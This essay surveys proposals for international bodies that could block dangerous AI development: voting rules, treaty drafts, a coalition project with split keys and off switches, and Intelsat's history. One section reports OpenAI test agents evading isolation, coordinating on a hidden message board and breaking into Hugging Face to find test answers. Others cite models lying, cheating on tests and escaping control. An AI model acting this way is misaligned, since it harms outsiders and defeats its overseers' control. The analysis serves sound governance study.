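# International committees with the power to block dangerous AI development

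## What a veto committee would be and what it could block

A veto committee for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international body whose members, alone or by a set number of votes, could stop an AI project. No such body exists. The term describes widely differing plans, all of which would let somebody outside the developer and its country forbid the training, use or release of a dangerous system. These plans concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which a handful of firms build.

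Some of those firms have themselves asked for outside control. On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the United Nations Security Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that people could lose control of the future to it (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). Amodei's requests, as reported by Hürriyet Daily News (2026), fell well short of a veto: a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents.

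The Security Council is the fifteen-member UN body responsible for international peace and security, and its decisions can bind every UN member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and any of them can defeat a resolution by voting no.

### Two opposite vetoes

The Council is where most people have met the word "veto", and there a veto stops the Council. The resolution fails, and whatever it would have prevented goes on. People who want a veto over AI usually mean the reverse, a no that stops the project. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, define the veto as formal authority to halt the later use or distribution of research once a credible risk of weaponisation appears. (They have universities, funders and conferences in mind, and say that their scheme needs no new treaty.)

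Tech Policy Press' *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* uses "veto" in the Council's sense. Governments in its proposed organisation would have veto power when defining the basic ethical standards, so an objection could leave the organisation with no standard to apply. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend "veto power", but they want it to let objectors block projects rather than rules.

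### Who wins a deadlock

The effect of a no vote depends on what happens to a project when the committee makes no decision. Either the project must wait until the committee approves it (a permission rule), or it can proceed unless the committee votes to halt it (a stop rule).

Suppose a developer wants to start a training run (the long computation that produces a model) larger than any before it. The committee has nine member governments, and any decision needs six votes. Four members think the run is safe enough, three think it is dangerous, and two abstain because they want more evidence.

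The members' opinions and the number of votes required can stay the same, and the outcome will still depend on whether the committee works by permission or by a stop rule. If it works by permission, a motion to approve the run gets four votes and fails, so the run does not start. The three worried members get their way without persuading anyone. If it works by a stop rule, a motion to halt the run gets three votes and fails, so the developer starts on schedule. The two abstainers will then get their evidence from the run itself, which may be a bad way to get it.

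Each of the nine members could instead have a veto, like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If a run needs the committee's permission, one worried government can then stop it, but if the committee has to vote to stop a run, one friendly government can protect it. That government would most likely be the host, where the developer or its data centres are located. A committee that has to vote to stop runs could therefore halt only the projects of countries that have no seat and no ally on the committee.

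If the committee deadlocks, a permission rule holds up projects even when they are safe, while a stop rule lets projects go ahead even when they are dangerous. Someone who thinks humanity might not recover from a single dangerous project will accept blocking many safe ones, but someone who expects large benefits and modest risks from AI will not.

There is a further difference, which I suspect matters as much in practice as the voting does.

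If developers can proceed until a committee halts them, they gain from silence and delay. Requiring them to get permission first gives them a reason to hand over evidence. The campaign group ControlAI proposes a regulator that would require frontier developers to get permission repeatedly, through licensing before, during and after development. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* also puts the burden of proof on developers, but they would have to show their own national authorities that a system will not cross agreed red lines.

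### Where a body could step in

A veto committee could intervene at roughly five points, and it would need different knowledge at each.

| Point | What a refusal would stop | What the body would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Construction, or delivery of the chips | How many AI chips the site will hold, who owns them, who will rent them |
| Starting a training run | The computation that produces the model | How many calculations (FLOP) the developer plans, on which chips and by what method; what its earlier models could do |
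| Internal use | Work and tests that the developer runs on its own premises | What the model can do, which safeguards are on, which networks it can reach, what has gone wrong so far |
| Release | Access for customers or the public | Test results for misuse and loss of control; how the developer would withdraw the model |
| Export of the model | Transfer of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to another country | Who receives them, how well the recipient guards them, whether anybody could disable the copies |

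A committee could monitor the early points more easily, but it would have a harder time judging the danger. Data centres are large and inspectors can count the chips inside, but they can learn little from the chips about whether a model trained on them will be dangerous. The evidence is much better by the time of release, but a veto at that point can prevent less.

Proposals differ in how early they would intervene in AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict training and research. It would cap the scale of training with compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of calculations, and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The paper acknowledges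 that new capabilities or methods of development could damage the scheme. Sahoo and colleagues would intervene later, with a veto that covers transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, would intervene even later. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that an interviewer at a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026 asked her whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier firm's models in an emergency. She said yes, as a condition of the sale. Such a switch might protect Barbados, but it would not stop a project anywhere else.

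### Harm before release: the Hugging Face break-in

A veto over release would apply before the public could use a system, but an incident during testing in July 2026 is the clearest reason to doubt that controlling release is enough. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

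The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI (2026) said in an update of 28 July that it had never intended to release it. A committee would therefore never have received an application to release the model.

A committee that could act earlier, at the start of training, might not have done better. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, which also took part in the break-in. A compute threshold high enough to allow GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have allowed the prototype too.

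Internal use is the stage relevant to this case. OpenAI had not applied its usual production safeguards to these tests. It later found that the production setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff over a day before the break-in. Both figures come from OpenAI's own retrospective tests, and it had improved its monitoring for the investigation, already knowing about the incident, so they may overstate how well these measures would have worked. Still, a body that could set conditions on internal testing would have had useful safeguards to demand.

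The committee would also have had to decide whether to allow the tests. OpenAI reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do at their most capable, and a committee needs such measurements before it can judge a release. If it forbade internal use until the test results were in, it would also forbid the tests. It would therefore have to license the testing, with terms for isolation and monitoring, which would involve it closely in a laboratory's daily work. A licence application would probably not have covered some of the details that mattered. For example, 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution.

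The committee would also have had to find out in time, and if it had relied on reports from OpenAI's management, it would have known no more than the management did. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what the message board was or why it mattered, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert.

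Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, helped investigate, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded May and June, when the behaviour developed.

This incident, which did limited damage, shows that a model can harm outsiders before anybody proposes to release it. A single incident cannot show how often such things will happen or how bad they could get. In response, OpenAI now requires its staff to pause the activity for the most severe alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a small-scale permission rule within one firm, because uncertainty is enough to stop the work.

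### What exists in late 2026

No international body can block an AI project. The UN General Assembly set up two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that writes an annual report, and the other, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, firms and civil society. Neither covers military AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) called them "mostly powerless". Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, says in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the power to slow AI development lies with a handful of companies and the few governments that host them.

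The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs a system of inspection and accounting, called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Sahoo and colleagues interpret its inspection rights as a kind of veto, but inspectors report what they find, and governments are responsible for stopping a programme. There is no similar inspectorate for AI.

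The autumn's diplomacy has not changed that. In the Paris Call of 9 November, developers of advanced models promised to set up mechanisms for interrupting their operation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The promise gives no outsider the right to use those mechanisms. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the text lacks enforcement power. Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk. The summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

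The United States and China have their own dialogue on "superintelligence", a word that US officials now use for AI in general. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists its aims as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and having a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The list does not include a power to halt the other side's projects. Some governments can act within their own jurisdiction, and the United States also restricts exports. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

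### Four positions and six questions

There are four positions on what, if anything, should fill the gap. The first is to create a treaty body that forbids dangerous training everywhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes building it around a coalition led by the United States and China. The second is for a coalition of countries to develop frontier AI together, with weighted votes and shared off switches. The third, more modest position is to set common standards and inspections but leave the blocking to individual states. Guterres's framework is close to this, and so is Britain's plan to seek a single set of global standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The fourth, held by the US government, is that no international body should have a veto. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council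 that worries about control justify neither a pause nor a new structure of global governance.

Six questions divide them:

- How many votes should it take to block a project?
- Would great powers let anybody block them?
- What have arms-control bodies actually been able to stop?
- Who should sit on the committee?
- Would a few firms and their host governments obey it?
- Could anybody verify and enforce a refusal?

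## Position one: a treaty body that forbids dangerous training

Researchers who want to ban superintelligence would forbid any training, in any country, that might lead to it, before anybody knows exactly where the danger begins. They concede that a ban is usually the wrong way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they make an exception here because they think humanity could not recover from losing control of a superintelligence.

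Two drafts show what such a treaty could look like. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It shares much of its wording with *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both set the same limits on training, but the bodies that would administer those limits are very different.

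### The argument from irreversible loss of control

Supporters of a treaty argue that nobody could correct the mistake of building an AI capable of permanently taking power from humans. A country can't prevent this by stopping only its own developers, because its rivals would carry on. They conclude that every country would be better off under a prohibition that binds them all.

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive the other large dangers they discuss, including AI-assisted biological attacks and wars. They are less sure it would survive a system that had escaped human control, which might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. They expect developers to have trouble preventing this, since an automated training process produces a model's behaviour and nobody can set its goals by hand.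 Current models lie to users and cheat on tests despite their developers' efforts. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, makes a similar argument in the online magazine Persuasion (June 2026), citing Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what goes on inside AI models.

This is good evidence that developers have imperfect control over today's models, but people can still switch those models off. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, for instance, OpenAI was able to investigate what its agents had done and tighten its safeguards. Nobody knows whether that would still be possible with a far more capable system, and it is hard to think of a safe way to test it.

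Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance would be enough to justify the MIRI agreement, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that somebody develops AI that outperforms humans at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is partly fair, but engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from its components, whereas the survey respondents were guessing. Somebody whose own guess is one in ten thousand has much less reason to accept a ban that might last for decades.

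Governments can lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary, but they can't undo extinction. An unnecessary ban would still do harm. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They suggest keeping the restrictions until research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a several-year record of solving its problems, but if that research stalled, the ban would only postpone the danger.

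The claim that no country can stop alone is easier to defend. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years, unless the two enforced the pause globally. These are estimates of how quickly others could reach the current frontier, and superintelligence may be much further off. Still, they suggest that a country that stopped alone would mostly be giving its lead to competitors.

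The argument's last step, that a common prohibition would serve every country, is its weakest. Miotti says that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower any government. This is true if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. But Scher and colleagues, responding to the worry that their agreement would help authoritarians, argue that an *aligned* superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A government that accepts both claims might decide that the chance of gaining such power is worth the risk.

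Suppose a government is confident that its rivals will stop. It sees a probability *p* of losing control of a superintelligence, values sole possession of one at *V*, and counts the catastrophe as a loss of *L*. Building then looks better than stopping when (1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*. If *p* is 10%, *V* would have to be more than a ninth of *L*, and few governments would value sole possession that highly relative to the death of their whole population. If *p* is 0.1%, *V* only has to exceed *L*/999, and a government bent on military dominance might think it does.

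So the prohibition appeals to leaders who already take the danger seriously. But even they might keep building if they expected their rivals to cheat, since by stopping they would lose their lead and leave most of the danger in place. Both drafts therefore devote many articles to inspection.

### Same limits, different committees

Both drafts contain a standing ban, which applies without any vote. Nobody may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low compared with recent training runs. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on that scale.

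Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need clearance, and smaller ones don't. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Under both drafts, the law would assume that anybody who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Otherwise, inspectors would have to prove it, which would be difficult because the drafts define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

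The drafts differ on who may clear a run, change the limits or order an inspection.

| | MIRI agreement | Draft treaty published with the book |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding body | Executive Council of the United States and China, which may later expand | Executive Council of 15: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
| Votes needed | Consensus | Simple majority; two thirds for exemptions from the limits |
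| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing | The agency may refuse, but silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Changing the training limits | Technical staff propose; either Council member can veto | Majority of members present and voting |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Consensus | Majority |
| Amending the articles | Consensus of the Council | Any party can block |

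Under the MIRI agreement, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training plans and update definitions day to day. Either the United States or China could veto its decisions. Other countries could join, but without a vote, and the Council could amend the agreement without them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying that it reflects who leads in AI and that a small Council can respond faster.

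If the two governments disagree, the ban usually stays as it is. Neither could raise the ceiling for itself or start a medium-sized run while the other objected, so this is a strict permission rule. But the same vetoes could protect a dangerous project. If the technical body ordered a pause because a run was showing worrying capabilities, the agreement as drafted would let the host government veto the order. An emergency cut in the training limits would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. China and the United States could each refuse a short-notice inspection of a data centre in their own country. Each would still have its own intelligence services, which the agreement expects it to use, and all the information the technical body collects.

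Deadlock also becomes less safe over time, because better algorithms let developers do more within a fixed limit. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without asking permission. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggested in December 2025 that progress might be as fast as sixtyfold a year for developers who are catching up, which would shorten the period to about fourteen months. Both drafts therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. If that research continued, somebody would have to keep lowering the limits, and under the MIRI agreement either government could refuse.

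The book's draft treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference of all member states above its council and a technical secretariat below. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have guaranteed seats on the agency's council but no veto. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to change the training limits on which the ban depends, even if the United States and China both voted no. Such a majority could tighten the limits on a country that was racing ahead, or loosen them, which the MIRI agreement would allow only if neither leading power objected. Amending the treaty's articles, including its purpose, would be far harder because any member state could block it.

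For medium-sized runs, the book's draft is formally closer to a stop rule, since a run can go ahead if the agency doesn't respond. The agency can prevent this by giving notice that it needs more time. It can do so as often as it likes, though the developer's government may appeal against excessive delay. An alert agency would in effect run a permission rule, but an overworked one might let runs through by missing the deadline.

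A state could leave either treaty with twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could face "protective actions", like any other outsider, if it seemed to be working towards superintelligence. These include sabotage and military strikes, which the drafts reserve for emergencies or for cases where sanctions and diplomacy have failed. Any single party with credible evidence could take such action without a council vote, and the council would review it afterwards.

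Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal from the treaty is a hard problem. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The United States or China would be much harder to disarm if it withdrew. Miotti finds the nuclear record more encouraging, because sceptics doubted non-proliferation too and no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, and by its supporters' own reasoning, an agreement against superintelligence could not survive even one such failure.

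### A ban that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a more permissive Conditional AI Safety Treaty, with no standing ban. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models, would choose a compute threshold and periodically examine models above it during development. Auditors would also check how well each developer secures its models and manages risk. If the institutes judged that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure its development paused.

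This treaty would block fewer safe projects. Governments might also find it easier to sign, since they wouldn't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. But it depends heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves consider immature. Rewording a prompt can change the results considerably, testers can't anticipate every dangerous capability, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

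The proposal is ambiguous about whether development may continue when the evidence is inconclusive, which matters a great deal. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which implies a permission rule. They also write that states should pause development if the institutes find that it does, which implies a stop rule. They don't specify how many institutes have to agree. Some of the most revealing tests require security clearance and deep access to the model, so perhaps only the institute in the developer's own country could run them. The others would then have to accept its results, which could leave the decision to that country's government.

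Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit models by what they can do. They propose limiting computation instead because they want to stop training before it produces a dangerous system, and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Tests during training would catch some problems early, but a model could still become dangerous between tests.

A limit on computation avoids this problem but is arbitrary. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier treaty proposals, including one by Miotti and Akash Wasil that sets the threshold at 10²¹ FLOP and one by the campaign group PauseAI that sets it at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues call their own numbers best guesses.

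### Why the companies get no vote

None of these proposals gives AI companies a vote on the rules. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the book's website, explains why. They expect the heads of the companies to object to any plan that would work, so a plan that needs Sam Altman's agreement is probably the wrong plan. Altman also couldn't save the world by agreeing. If he tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft might replace him, and if he succeeded, another developer would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust most of the executives personally, based on public reports and private dealings, though they say they would like to be wrong.

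The conflict of interest would be reason enough even without this judgment of character, because a company that hopes to profit from a model has a motive to find it safe. It is less clear how a committee would manage without the companies' knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that policymakers need experts on chips, data centres and monitoring, and that skill in building more capable AI doesn't entitle anyone to a veto. That seems right for a fixed ban on large training runs. But a body that judged individual models would need people who know how to test them, and Scholefield and colleagues report that some developers claim they can draw out a model's abilities better than outsiders can. Developers could give evidence to such a body without having a vote on its decisions.

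AI companies might not need a vote of their own. Under the MIRI agreement, an American company that won over its own government would benefit from the American veto.

### The missing political will

Even supporters of a treaty doubt that governments are ready for one. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and in the July 2026 conference version of their paper they still write that the political will does not exist. Miotti finds very little interest in Washington in international cooperation, and the US government has since rejected any new structure of global governance.

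A prohibition has some support outside government. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for superintelligence to be prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Miotti lists Susan Rice, Steve Bannon and Admiral Mike Mullen among those who called for a prohibition, and counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned of extinction. The range of people is unusually wide, but the three Americans are all former officials, and signing a statement is much easier than giving up a lead in AI.

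MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that many policies lack political will until they suddenly gain it, and that a near miss, public pressure or better understanding among policymakers could change this quickly. It also describes a gradual route. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits later, once they had worked on ways to verify them, and other countries would join after that. The incident-warning channel in the current US–China dialogue resembles one part of this plan, but it doesn't commit either government to the rest.

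Scholefield and colleagues also suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to be required to report incidents. But hoping for a crisis is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversibility, because the crisis would have to be frightening enough to change American and Chinese policy yet mild enough for people to recover from it. In the meantime, AI chips would keep spreading, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may start building large secret facilities. An agreement reached after a crisis could therefore be harder to enforce than one reached now.

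## Position two: a coalition project with weighted votes and shared off switches

Allied countries that can't agree to ban the most powerful AI could instead build it together and agree to prohibit anyone else from building it. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out such a plan, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites.

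MacAskill calls the plan a work in progress and thinks its specifics are almost certainly off, and he doesn't intend to continue this line of research. He has become more hesitant about the idea since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI systems safe, and that AI will speed up AI research less dramatically than he had feared. Still, he gives numbers, so readers can work out who could block which decisions.

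### Nine founders and one project

The founders would be the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and four countries that chipmaking depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Other countries and large companies could buy a stake later.

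Members would need the project's approval to train any model of their own with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling in the MIRI agreement. They would also have to let the project check that the model wasn't gaining the ability to automate AI research.

A country that stayed outside could remain "in good standing" by keeping to the same limit and not attacking members. In return, it would get a share of the profits, restricted access to the models, trade in AI products and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill relies on these rewards and penalties, whereas the MIRI drafts would also permit sabotage and military strikes if needed.

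As a veto committee, the project's board would therefore decide both what happens to its own models and whether anyone else may train a large one. But every government voting on the board would also be a shareholder, so it would have the same motive as an AI company to judge a profitable model safe.

### Counting the votes

Votes are weighted by equity. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% is reserved for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries can vote.

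Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the goals it should follow, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

A major decision needs the support of two thirds of the nine founders, or six, so any four can block it. The four chipmaking countries could do this, and so could Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands, which together would own only 7.5% of the project if the eight smaller founders divided their 15% equally. The United States can block any major decision alone because it holds more than a third of the votes.

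The United States might also meet the two-thirds share alone, depending on who else has votes. MacAskill doesn't say clearly whether the reserved 10% carries any votes.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 52/67, or 77.6% | None |
| Founders and the reserved 10% | 52/77, or 67.5% | None |
| Founders and 23% bought by countries | 52/90, or 57.8% | 8 points |
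| All of it | 52/100, or 52% | 14.7 points |

The first two rows apply if companies buy the whole 23%, or before anyone has bought any of it. The United States then has the required two thirds by itself, and only the founders' rule restrains it. If the 23% is still unsold, its allies' votes would start to matter once countries had bought more than one percentage point, because 52 is exactly two thirds of 78. If the reserved 10% carries no votes, countries would have to buy more than eleven points. The reserve may well carry no votes, because the board would seat only countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the reserve would be spread too thinly to bring many countries up to that level.

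Countries that bought the whole 23% would have less influence than the table suggests. The nine founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two thirds, so if they agree, nobody else can block them, even if China bought the entire 23%. Outsiders would matter when the founders were divided. If three of the smaller founders voted no, for instance, the United States and the other five would have about 61.4% of all votes and would need another 5.3 points from outsiders to reach two thirds.

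The founders' rule is therefore the allies' most dependable protection, but Forethought's draft treaty, which MacAskill attached to the plan, omits it. The draft requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including amendments to the treaty. Read literally, it would let a United States with 67.5% of the votes deploy any model and rewrite the treaty without any ally's support. The omission is probably an oversight in a sketch, but the allies would have to make sure a real treaty corrected it.

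They would also have to make sure starting a training run counts as a major decision. MacAskill gives two lists of major decisions, and neither includes it. Both lists are open-ended, so negotiators could add it, but under the current lists the United States could start a run over the objections of all eight allies. The allies would have some indirect influence, because the project must follow a responsible scaling policy (rules that tie further development to safety measures), and adopting one takes two thirds of the votes. The lists also omit internal testing, the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened.

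The plan requires approval to deploy or release a model, so a deadlocked vote blocks both. But enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so a deadlock over enforcement protects whoever broke the treaty. If the United States trained a forbidden model, it could vote down any response.

### Off switches and split weights

MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project's data centres once they had produced AGI. No voting rule would prevent that, so he proposes two physical checks.

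The first is to put half of the computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, with off switches that the leaders of every founding country can use. He doesn't specify whether one leader could shut everything down alone. If one leader could, the switch would be a much stronger veto than any vote, and New Zealand could halt the entire project. A government could also threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that danger but make an emergency shutdown slower.

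MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse such switches. He mentions Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, so an ally could withdraw its contribution but not stop the rest. Under either version, the allies would need confidence that their switches would work on American soil after the American government had turned against them, when soldiers or engineers might disconnect the switches. Locks built into the chips might help.

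The second check is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them takes two thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Suppose the secret *s* is the key that decrypts the weights. The project hides it in a polynomial of degree five,

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where the other coefficients are random and the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. Each of the nine founders receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the whole curve, and therefore *s*. Five points leave every possible value of *s* equally likely, so five founders who pool their parts learn nothing.

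Four founders can thus keep the model locked, just as four can block a vote. But the United States loses the special position its equity gives it on the board. It holds one of the nine parts, like everyone else, so six allies could decrypt the weights without its consent. American negotiators would presumably demand a second lock of their own.

Splitting the key mainly protects a model in storage. In practice, computers have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the project would want to run it constantly. A government that controlled one of the data centres might be able to copy the decrypted weights there, and it would then no longer need its partners' keys. MacAskill proposes the scheme only "if technically feasible", which depends largely on preventing this kind of copying.

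### How Intelsat voted

MacAskill took the idea of weighted votes with extra hurdles from Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which offers the satellite organisation Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance. In 1962, the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The US government first considered making a separate deal with each country. Pelton, who once worked at COMSAT, recounts in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* (2025) that European governments negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. COMSAT became Intelsat's manager and largest owner.

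Each member had votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but on fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, it needed at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European votes.

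The Europeans could block some of these matters, such as contracts and launches for the first global system, for only 60 days. If the committee had not decided by then, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan could supply exactly enough votes. The United States had insisted on bringing those three countries into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

This deadline made sense for satellites, where the main danger of a deadlock was delay. Under the same rule, refusing a dangerous AI model would only delay it by two months, and MacAskill sensibly leaves the deadline out.

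Intelsat did what its founders wanted. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, and the rival system that the Soviet Union launched in 1971 stayed small.

This is good evidence that a coalition with one dominant member can build something quickly, but much weaker evidence that the other members could stop that member. The committee's decisions concerned equipment and money, and most were unanimous. Nobody had to stop the United States from launching something that might have been enormously profitable and catastrophic.

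American control declined, as the 1964 agreement had led everybody to expect. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, reducing the founders' shares in proportion, so the United States could have fallen from 61% to about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). The agreement was also temporary. The permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and gradually took management away from COMSAT.

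The new terms also ended the American veto. Under the 1971 treaty (text from the Aerospace Corporation, 2021), the board of governors could pass a substantive decision with the support of either four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. In 1996, GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, put COMSAT's stake at 19%, still the largest. Congress called for full privatisation in 2000, according to GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004), and Intelsat became a private company the following year.

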